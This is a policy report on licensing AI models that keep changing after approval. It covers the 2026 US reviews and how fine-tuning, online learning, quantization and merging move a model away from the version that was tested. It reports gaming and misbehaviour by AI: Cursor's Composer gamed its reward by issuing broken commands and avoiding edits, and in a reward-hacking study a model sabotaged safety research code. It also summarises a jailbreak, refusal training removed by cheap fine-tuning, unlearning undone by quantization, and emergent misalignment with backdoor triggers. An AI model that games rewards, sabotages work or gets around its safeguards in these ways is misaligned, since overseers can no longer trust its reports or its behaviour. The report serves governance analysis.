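# Licensing AI models that keep changing after approval

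## What an approval covers, and why the model does not stay fixed

A license for an AI model is an official permission that the model's release or use depends on. In this report, a review that is voluntary on paper also counts as a license if a company in practice waits for its outcome. Regulators have long licensed drugs and aircraft by having testers examine a product that the maker submits. The permission holds as long as what leaves the factory matches what they examined. AI models fit this arrangement badly because their makers keep changing them after release. A company may train its model further, ship an update under nearly the same name, or let customers adapt it, so the model people use in December may be rather different from the one officials tested in June.

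### Weights, training and testing

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of weights: billions of numbers that determine, through a long fixed calculation, what text the model produces in answer to a given input. Training is the process that sets them. The developer starts with random weights, runs the model on a passage of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and then nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

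new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the error grows with that weight)

Pretraining repeats this process over trillions of words. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so the developer fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the released model is one of these.

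Training a model after release uses the same arithmetic as training it before release. Fine-tuning can also change a model a lot with little effort. An article in Lawfare gives the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in his style. It also mentions "badLlama", a version of Meta's downloadable Llama model with all the original safeguards removed.

A safety evaluation tests one checkpoint, usually together with the safeguards that limit harmful use. Some tests measure capability, meaning what the model can do when testers prompt and equip it well. Others measure propensity, meaning what it tends to do, such as refuse, flatter, deceive or ignore instructions. A third group tests the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs.

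Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of an updated model, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes tests of capability, propensity and safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. To measure capability, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's hacking skills with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off and ran a tabletop exercise with PhD-level biologists to see how far it could help someone make a biological weapon. To measure propensity, it checked, among other things, how often the model ignored explicit constraints or reached for resources outside its test environment. Outside testers then attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic concedes that its automated audit of the model's behavior gives less visibility into very long tasks and settings where several models work together, so even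 on the day of release the results covered only a sample of the model's behavior.

An official who grants a license on such results assumes that they belong to one identifiable model, that one round of testing is enough, and that the findings will remain true while people use the model. These assumptions nearly hold for an unchanged checkpoint, since the same weights with the same safeguards will keep behaving in much the same way. The exact version that testers examined is the approved baseline, and the license protects the public only to the extent that the model in service still resembles it.

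### The American reviews of 2026

In the United States, official approval of general-purpose models went from proposal to something like practice in about nine weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, President Trump abandoned a draft order that would have set a 90-day review window, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. On June 2, he signed Executive Order 14409, with a 30-day window.

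In Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework. The testing process was to include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help select those partners. The partners receive the model early, so the general public may wait longer than 30 days. Section 3(c) states that none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

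Ten days later the government forced a model off the market by another route. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, again one model with two levels of safeguards. On June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

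The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding work. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. The remedy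 Anthropic describes, which officials accepted, was a better safeguard entirely outside the model's weights.

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26 OpenAI opened a limited preview of three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners. It said this was at the government's request and that it planned a general release within weeks. In early July the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report that Holmberg (2026) cites in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.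 The launch included three models at different prices, and it is not public whether officials tested each one.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, and White House staff went through it with the large AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. The order had made the benchmark secret, but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not oblige anyone to "broadcast" it. What outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, though the capabilities and risks are not clearly defined. It says the model is kept in a high-security environment during the review, with limited employee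 access and detailed logs of who opens it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it does not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models it covers among the questions outsiders could not settle.

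### Voluntary review or license

The administration's position, as stated in the order, is that companies can choose whether to take part and that no one needs permission to release a model. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress without taking sides, reads the order the same way. Its report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing, and identifies a possible weakness in this approach, which is that major developers could decline to take part. OpenAI also presented its limited preview as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. No one has published any legal order to OpenAI.

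In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues from the sequence of events that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. He grants that no single step created a licensing regime. But within two weeks of disclaiming any power to license, the government had taken Anthropic's best models away from the public, and two weeks after that OpenAI gave up its planned open launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" and wrote that the company was working with the government to reach general availability. Conner sees the export controls as a standing threat to anyone who might refuse a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime", as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Washington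 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

A more cautious forecast from June falls between these. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), lawyers at Ropes & Gray accepted that the order was voluntary but thought companies could come to feel they must comply with its review windows and its tier of trusted partners.

One weakness in Conner's case is that the export controls did not come from Executive Order 14409. They were imposed on a model already on sale, over a specific report about its safeguards, which is closer to a product recall than to a refusal of permission. However, the disclaimer in Section 3(c) applies only to Section 3, so it never limited what the Commerce Department could do under export law. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes what the department dropped on June 30 as a license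 requirement. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests that passing the process was mandatory.

In June and July, two of the leading developers each kept a model from the general public until the government agreed to its release. For the purposes of this report, that permission is a license, whatever its legal name. There is too little on the record to tell whether every later release has waited for the same permission. The dispute is also narrower than it looks, because Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process, and Conner wants Congress to write such a statute.

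### What happens to an updated version

European law has explicit rules for when a developer improves a model that the government has already reviewed. The American scheme may have such rules too, but no public document states them.

The order does not specify whether it covers later versions of a model. Section 3 concerns "model(s) under development" and "new AI models", and the text contains nothing about versions, updates or further training. Because the NSA's threshold is a level of cyber capability, an update that brought a weaker model up to that level would presumably be covered. For a model already above the threshold, the text allows two readings. If every later version also counts as a covered frontier model, each routine update could be subject to its own 30-day review. If only the first version counts, the developer can change the model freely afterwards.

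The only detail about changing models in press accounts of the framework concerns the period before release. According to Nolan, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints. The officials understood that a mid-training checkpoint is poor evidence about the finished product. The same reasoning applies to a model that has changed in the three months after launch, but none of the reports mentions a rule for that case.

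Two other documents give hints about how updates might be treated. In its June 30 post, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. Judging by the post, the promise would not cover minor updates, and Anthropic would decide which updates are minor. The Congressional Research Service quotes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to "major new models" both before and after public release. Testers can therefore return to a model once it is in use, though "major" is also undefined. A way to detect material changes made after the main training run seems to be missing. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, argues that any threshold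 for review should come with one, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can alter what a model does while using little computing power.

Fable 5.1 appeared on September 1, two months after Fable 5's return. It scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5. Anthropic judged the underlying model's cyber capabilities the strongest of any model it had released, though still in the lower risk category of its own compliance framework. The company also loosened the safeguards to let Fable 5.1 help users find software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The June report that led to the shutdown had mainly been about prompting Fable 5 into identifying vulnerabilities.

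There may be good reasons for that. Anthropic had argued all along that such work is mostly defensive, and it reports that the new safeguards interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often. But the version that officials approved on June 30 differs from the version on sale in September in both what it can do and what its safeguards allow. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions work with the government on access programs for vetted users but no federal review of the new model before release, though one may have taken place in private.

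### The model as a finished product

The problem is that officials approve one version of a model while the public goes on to use others.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, described a more extreme form of it before any of these events. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), he argues that several approaches to AI regulation treat a model as a finished product with fixed capacities, and that they will fit badly once models can learn online, with their weights updating from their own use while they are in service. When he wrote, in December 2025, no AI company had released a general-purpose model that did this, although the coding company Cursor was already updating its Tab model several times a day.

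Wilf-Townsend describes two ways that continued learning could undermine an approval. It could add capabilities, so that a model that could not carry out a cyberattack at launch later can. It could also change the model's propensities, for example by bringing back a bias that the developer had trained out. An audit before launch would catch neither change. He imagines a model that passes its tests for help with biological weapons and is then used in a drug company or a university laboratory, where months of ordinary use slowly add the knowledge that the testers had found missing. Laws that select models by the computing power used to train them would also become less effective, since that figure would no longer track what a model can do. If each user's copy learns separately, there are at least as many models as users, which he thinks could end the regulation of models as such.

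Wilf-Townsend calls all this speculative. Online learning may never work well enough, or may amount to little more than a better memory. The case of Fable 5.1 suggests that the mismatch does not depend on online learning, since a developer's ordinary updates already move a model away from its approved baseline. Online learning would add a loss of control. When Anthropic ships an update, a regulator knows whom to ask for the new version and who can test it. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer builds a model that does not discriminate by race, and a software firm adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then gradually and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through daily use, and is the person least able to notice the change.

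## How an approved model changes, and how far its behavior moves

The insurance agent in Wilf-Townsend's example changes a model just by using it, which is one of the rarer ways for a model to leave its approved baseline. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for altering a model after its initial training and sorts them by six properties. The two that matter most to a regulator are what part of the system changes and how long the change lasts. Fine-tuning rewrites the weights and produces a new file. Online learning adds each change on top of the earlier ones. An instruction in a prompt may be gone when the conversation ends. Afdideh and colleagues deliberately leave out filters and other controls around a model, so the new classifier that got Fable 5 back on the market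 would not be on their list.

### Further training by the developer

In the most familiar kind of change, the developer trains a saved checkpoint further and replaces the old model with the result. Cursor did this with Composer, the model behind its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so any difference between the two comes from later training. Cursor says version 2.5 is substantially better at long tasks and complex instructions. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the new version rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price.

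Capability can change a lot between versions of a model. Fable 5.1 scored more than twice as high on scientific tasks as Fable 5 did less than three months earlier, though the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from further training of the same weights. Routine product updates tend to produce smaller changes. When GitHub replaced the model that completes code in its Copilot assistant, programmers accepted suggestions at a 12% higher rate and kept 20% more of the suggested characters, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*.

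Version names are a poor guide to the kind of update. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to headlines collected in *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab followed its Inkling-Small model with Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on a general index of model ability, compared with 13 for the original. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports that the company improved the pretraining as well as the reinforcement learning. That makes Inkling 2 Small closer to a new model than to a refresh of the old one.

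The best-known change in propensity came from an update that kept the model's name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newer version. Within days, users noticed that it flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and finished about a day later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes that each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and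 launched anyway. OpenAI published no figure for how much more the model flattered people, so the episode is weak evidence about the size of the shift. It is much stronger evidence that such shifts are hard to detect, because OpenAI had both versions and a full set of tests and still missed a change that ordinary users noticed at once.

### Learning from use

Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, is the clearest working case of online learning. It handles over 400 million requests a day. The training data are the programmers' own reactions: they either accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or they don't. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the three Cursor engineers illustrate the method with a simple reward. The model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for offering nothing. If a suggestion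 has a probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. Training that raises the average reward therefore teaches the model to stay silent when its chances are worse than that. The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated, and also takes account of a suggestion's length.

This kind of training needs fresh data from the model it is adjusting, since reactions to last week's version don't show how people would respond to today's. Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint, collects reactions, trains on them and repeats. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The weights don't change while a programmer types, and each checkpoint is a separate file that someone could in principle test.

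*Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (C# Corner, 2025) dates the release of Cursor's updated tab-suggestion model to September 12, 2025. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers worked at the same pace, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the measured gain came from the model being more selective about when to make suggestions, which is a change in propensity.

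Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that does far more than complete a line. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from real use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs a set of regression tests. If the new checkpoint passes, Cursor releases it. The gains were small in a comparison on live users. The agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

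Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward included no penalty for code it didn't write. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

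The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a similar but hypothetical decline in safety. Users of a coding assistant object when it refuses a request, most of them for legitimate reasons, and the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, without anyone attacking it. Composer's avoidance of edits arose in the same way, from a reward that favored a habit the developer did not want. A model's skills and safety training are held in the same weights, so the developer has no separate safety component to leave unchanged.

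No frontier laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model that learns this way in service as of late 2026. Wilf-Townsend found none in December 2025, and the Oxford analysis reached the same conclusion a month later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that praising an ordinary chatbot in a chat has no effect on its weights. In July 2026, no team had yet built the full loop in which a model acts, gathers experience and writes the lessons back into its weights, according to 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026). Public announcements since then don't change that conclusion. Composer comes closest, but it is a specialized coding agent, and Cursor's staff designed the loop and decide whether each version is released.

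*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a research method in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model generates notes, such as a list of the passage's implications, and then fine-tunes itself on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to better answers. The researchers tested the model on questions about the passages without showing it the text. It answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passages alone and 47.0% correctly with SEAL. Accuracy on earlier passages fell as the model trained on later ones. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, is one reason a laboratory might hesitate to deploy such a system.

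NVIDIA's researchers have tried a shorter update cycle. In their technique, End-to-End Test-Time Training, a model keeps updating weights by predicting the next word of the text it is reading (S&P Global, 2026). If these updates are discarded when the model finishes the text, a regulator would have no new file to examine, even though the answer came from weights that differed from the approved baseline.

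### Fine-tuning by customers

Customers can change a model without touching most of its weights. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose that W is one of the large tables of weights inside the model. The customer keeps W frozen and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new table = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. A company can store this pair, called an adapter, separately, attach it when a request comes in and detach it afterwards.

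A model can still learn a great deal through a small adapter. According to 极客公园, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, concluded that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in most practical cases, and that even rank 1 is enough for reinforcement learning. The Chinese laboratory Mind Lab then used LoRA for reinforcement learning on a model with about a trillion weights, with roughly a tenth of the usual compute. Its own Macaron V1 adds each skill through a separate adapter. It attaches four adapters of a billion weights each to a frozen model of 744 billion weights, for conversation, agent work, coding and user interfaces.

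Fine-tuning has also become cheap, and some companies now release models specifically for others to fine-tune. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) presents a downloadable model of 975 billion weights for people to "make their own". The company's later Inkling 2 Small can do much of the fine-tuning itself. In a demonstration reported by 智东西, it wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and fixed its own errors while fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and reduced prediction error on unseen data by about 15%.

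The same access can remove safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, undid the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data weakened refusals, though less severely. The model and its price are old, but the finding matters for a license because a customer who trains on harmless data has done nothing wrong and may not know that the model's behavior has changed.

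### Smaller, cheaper and merged copies

Developers often sell one model in several sizes, and they commonly make the smaller ones by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate answers produced by a large "teacher" model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its large model. One student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when trained directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher.

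Propensities can pass to the student too, even through data that seem to contain nothing relevant. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls, had it write number sequences, then filtered the sequences and trained a student on them. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A regulator would not have caught the transfer by checking the training data, but would at least have had some warning of it from knowing the student's lineage.

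Quantization changes a model without any new training data. The developer rounds each weight to fewer bits, for example from 16 to 4, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. The rounding changes the model's probabilities for the next word. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* mentions a large mismatch in these probabilities when the company ran its coding model at lower precision during training. The company corrected the mismatch by changing the training method.

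Converting a model to a lower-precision number format often reduces its capability only slightly. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports over half a million evaluations of versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Versions in an 8-bit floating-point format lost effectively no accuracy, and those in a well-tuned 8-bit integer format lost 1–3%.

An important exception is unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous or private material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they retained 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the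 same values as the original weights. An examiner who tested only the full-precision model would have approved a safeguard that the 4-bit version lacked.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It needs no further training and can produce abilities that none of the parent models has. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) merged a Japanese language model with two models specialized in mathematics, using an automated search to choose the proportions. The merged model solved 52.0% of a set of mathematics problems written in Japanese, compared with 30.0% for the best parent. Approving the three parents separately would have revealed little about this improvement.

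### Changes that leave the weights alone

A company can also alter what surrounds the model. It can give the model a memory of earlier conversations, connect it to tools such as a web browser, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), or let it use more computation on each answer. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that memories and revised instructions are cheap, open to inspection and easy to reverse, so businesses will adopt them well before routine weight updates. According to the Oxford analysis, if a model retrieves harmful information from a document, the company can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

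A change that is easy to reverse can still have a large effect. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed a code change that had restored old instructions, and said the underlying language model was not involved. The instructions were in effect for 16 hours.

Testers can directly measure how extra computation raises a model's capability. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each. With 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, it solved 93%. 极客公园 describes a more modest effect that Mind Lab found in a small model with one adapter. On a similar competition, a single attempt was right 36.44% of the time, and a majority vote over repeated attempts 43.78%. Voting across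 198 different adapters raised this to 48.67%. An examiner who has seen a model's weights therefore can't determine what it can do without also knowing how much computation each answer will get.

Memory and prompts may still be limited in what they can add. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the plausible but unproven suggestion that learning from context mostly recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones.

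### Whether a small update has a small effect

The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect, and the most striking evidence for this comes from experiments on a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Officials therefore can't safely approve an update without review just because it used little data or computation, changed few weights, or was confined to one narrow subject.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and receives code with a security hole, without any warning. The examples contain nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model unrelated, open-ended questions. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model's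 rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples asked for it for a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples mattered more than the code itself. The researchers also trained a model that misbehaved only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt, so tests without the marker would have missed the misbehavior.

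Later work shrank the update further. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. They got up to 40% misaligned answers, produced the effect in a model with half a billion weights, and in one experiment needed just one rank-1 adapter. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer's own training can cause the effect. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and when they later asked it to help write safety research code, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time.

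*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly tells users to seek urgent care 85% of the time at first, 90% after medical fine-tuning, and 20% after a new prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The case mixes invented and measured figures, and these three are invented for illustration.

The experiment used a Qwen model with half a billion weights and 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms. The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases, an already poor rate. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful medical advice lowered the rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while fine-tuning on correct medical advice with identical settings produced no significant change. The results support the view that bad data can do harm quickly, but not the idea that fine-tuning on correct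 advice makes models dangerous.

For licensing, the more common worry is a well-meant update that changes something its maker didn't intend to change. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured such side effects in models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. For each update, they defined an intended area, such as medical questions, and compared the old and new models on a pool of 34,136 mostly multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. They counted how often the chosen answer changed outside the intended area, for better or worse. The table gives their results for LoRA updates, with the figure for Qwen2.5-7B first and the one for Llama-3.1-8B second.

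| Update | Training examples | Answers changed inside the intended area | Answers changed outside it | Net accuracy outside it (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | 2,000 | 22.1% / 23.8% | 9.9% / 15.9% | +1.1 / +0.8 |
| Legal questions | 2,000 | 24.2% / 35.9% | 9.5% / 15.6% | +0.2 / −0.5 |
| New rule for filing news articles | 2,000 | 23.7% / 25.4% | 21.8% / 30.5% | −10.5 / −11.0 |
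| Replacing facts with false ones | 400 | 87.6% / 91.9% | 98.1% / 81.3% | −68.2 / −52.0 |

Rerunning the unchanged models with the questions grouped differently changed 0.7% of Qwen's answers and slightly under 1% of Llama's, because of tiny rounding differences. The medical update to Qwen therefore changed about fourteen times as many answers outside medicine as these rounding differences did. The update corrected some answers and made others wrong, so average accuracy barely changed and a regulator who looked only at the average would have missed the effect.

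The filing rule shows how an update can change more than intended. It was meant to teach the model to file articles about science and technology under business, but business was always option C in the training data, so the model partly learned to choose C. Outside news, more than 80% of the answers that changed became C. When the order of the options was shuffled during training, the model still learned the intended rule, and unintended changes on Qwen fell from 21.8% to 7.9%. The smallest set of examples, 400 false facts, did by far the most damage.

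The subject of an update did not predict where answers would change. When Usama and Qadir asked a model to judge which questions fell within an update's stated subject, its judgments predicted the changed answers outside that subject about as well as guessing. The closeness of the original decision did predict them. A small shift in probabilities could reverse a decision if the old model had given its top two choices 45% and 40%, but a much larger shift was needed if it had given them 80% and 10%.

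They measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL = sum over the options of (old probability) × log(old probability ÷ new probability)

They proved that a decision can flip only if the KL divergence is at least half the square of the gap between the top two options. For the confident decision above, with a gap of 0.7, that minimum is 0.245. For the close one, with a gap of 0.05, it is 0.00125, about 200 times smaller. Across 256 trained variants, the average KL divergence outside the intended area had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of answers changed there. So a small update does have a small effect if its size is measured by the change in the model's outputs. The number of weights, the training examples and the stated subject are not adequate substitutes for that measurement.

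Many updates change little. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for the correct final number, was the only type of update in the study that barely affected other answers when the starting model was already strong. Usama and Qadir also tested ten public fine-tunes made by other people, which changed 6–14% of answers but moved net accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Many of the altered answers were close calls. For the medical and legal updates, 74–85% of the changes outside the intended area also appeared in at least two other altered models.

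Developers can also reduce the effect by adding a penalty whenever the new model departs from the old one's answers on other questions. The penalty cut unintended changes by a factor of three to seven in the LoRA medical and legal updates, but on one of the two main models it also reduced a small medical gain.

These experiments don't establish how a frontier model behaves after an update. The models tested are mostly small and old, and choosing a lettered answer is much simpler than working for hours as an agent. In open-ended chat, the effect of an update is also hard to measure, because rerunning the unchanged model altered the substance of 11–21% of answers.

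### How many descendants one model can have

The number of variants is a problem even if most of them are harmless. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, gives some idea of the scale. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models there and reconstructed family trees from the parent models that uploaders had named. Some trees span many generations of fine-tuning. In April 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 public models derived from its Qwen family alone.

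These totals include hobby projects, abandoned experiments and near-duplicates, so they overstate the number of models that matter to a regulator. They also exclude all private variants. 极客公园 reports that the hosting company Fireworks AI can serve hundreds of adapters on a single base model and choose among them for each request. None of those adapters has to appear on a public site.

Model A is a hypothetical model pretrained with 3×10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale typical of large commercial models. A regulator has approved one exact version. Over the next 90 days, the developer refreshes the model 12 times and releases each refresh in three sizes and two precisions. Customers make 40 fine-tuned variants. The developer also runs an offshoot that learns from use and saves a checkpoint four times a day.

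| Source of descendants | Calculation | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's refreshes | 12 refreshes × 3 sizes × 2 precisions | 72 |
| Customer fine-tunes | 40 variants | 40 |
| Online-learning offshoot | 4 checkpoints × 90 days | 360 |
| Total | | 472 |

One approved model thus has 472 descendants within three months, or about five new ones a day. These rates are plausible. A refresh every seven or eight days is about the interval between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, though few developers sustain that pace for a quarter. Four checkpoints a day is slightly slower than the fastest schedule Cursor reports for Composer.

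The descendants also differ in how far they can drift. If each refresh changed 1% of the answers to a fixed set of questions, the twelfth refresh could differ from the approved baseline on at most 12% of them, and on fewer if later changes overlapped with or reversed earlier ones. The same calculation for the offshoot's 360 checkpoints gives 360%, which sets no limit. Its last checkpoint might still behave almost exactly like Model A, but that could not be confirmed from a record of 360 small steps, only by comparing the last checkpoint directly with the approved baseline.

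## Choosing what the license covers

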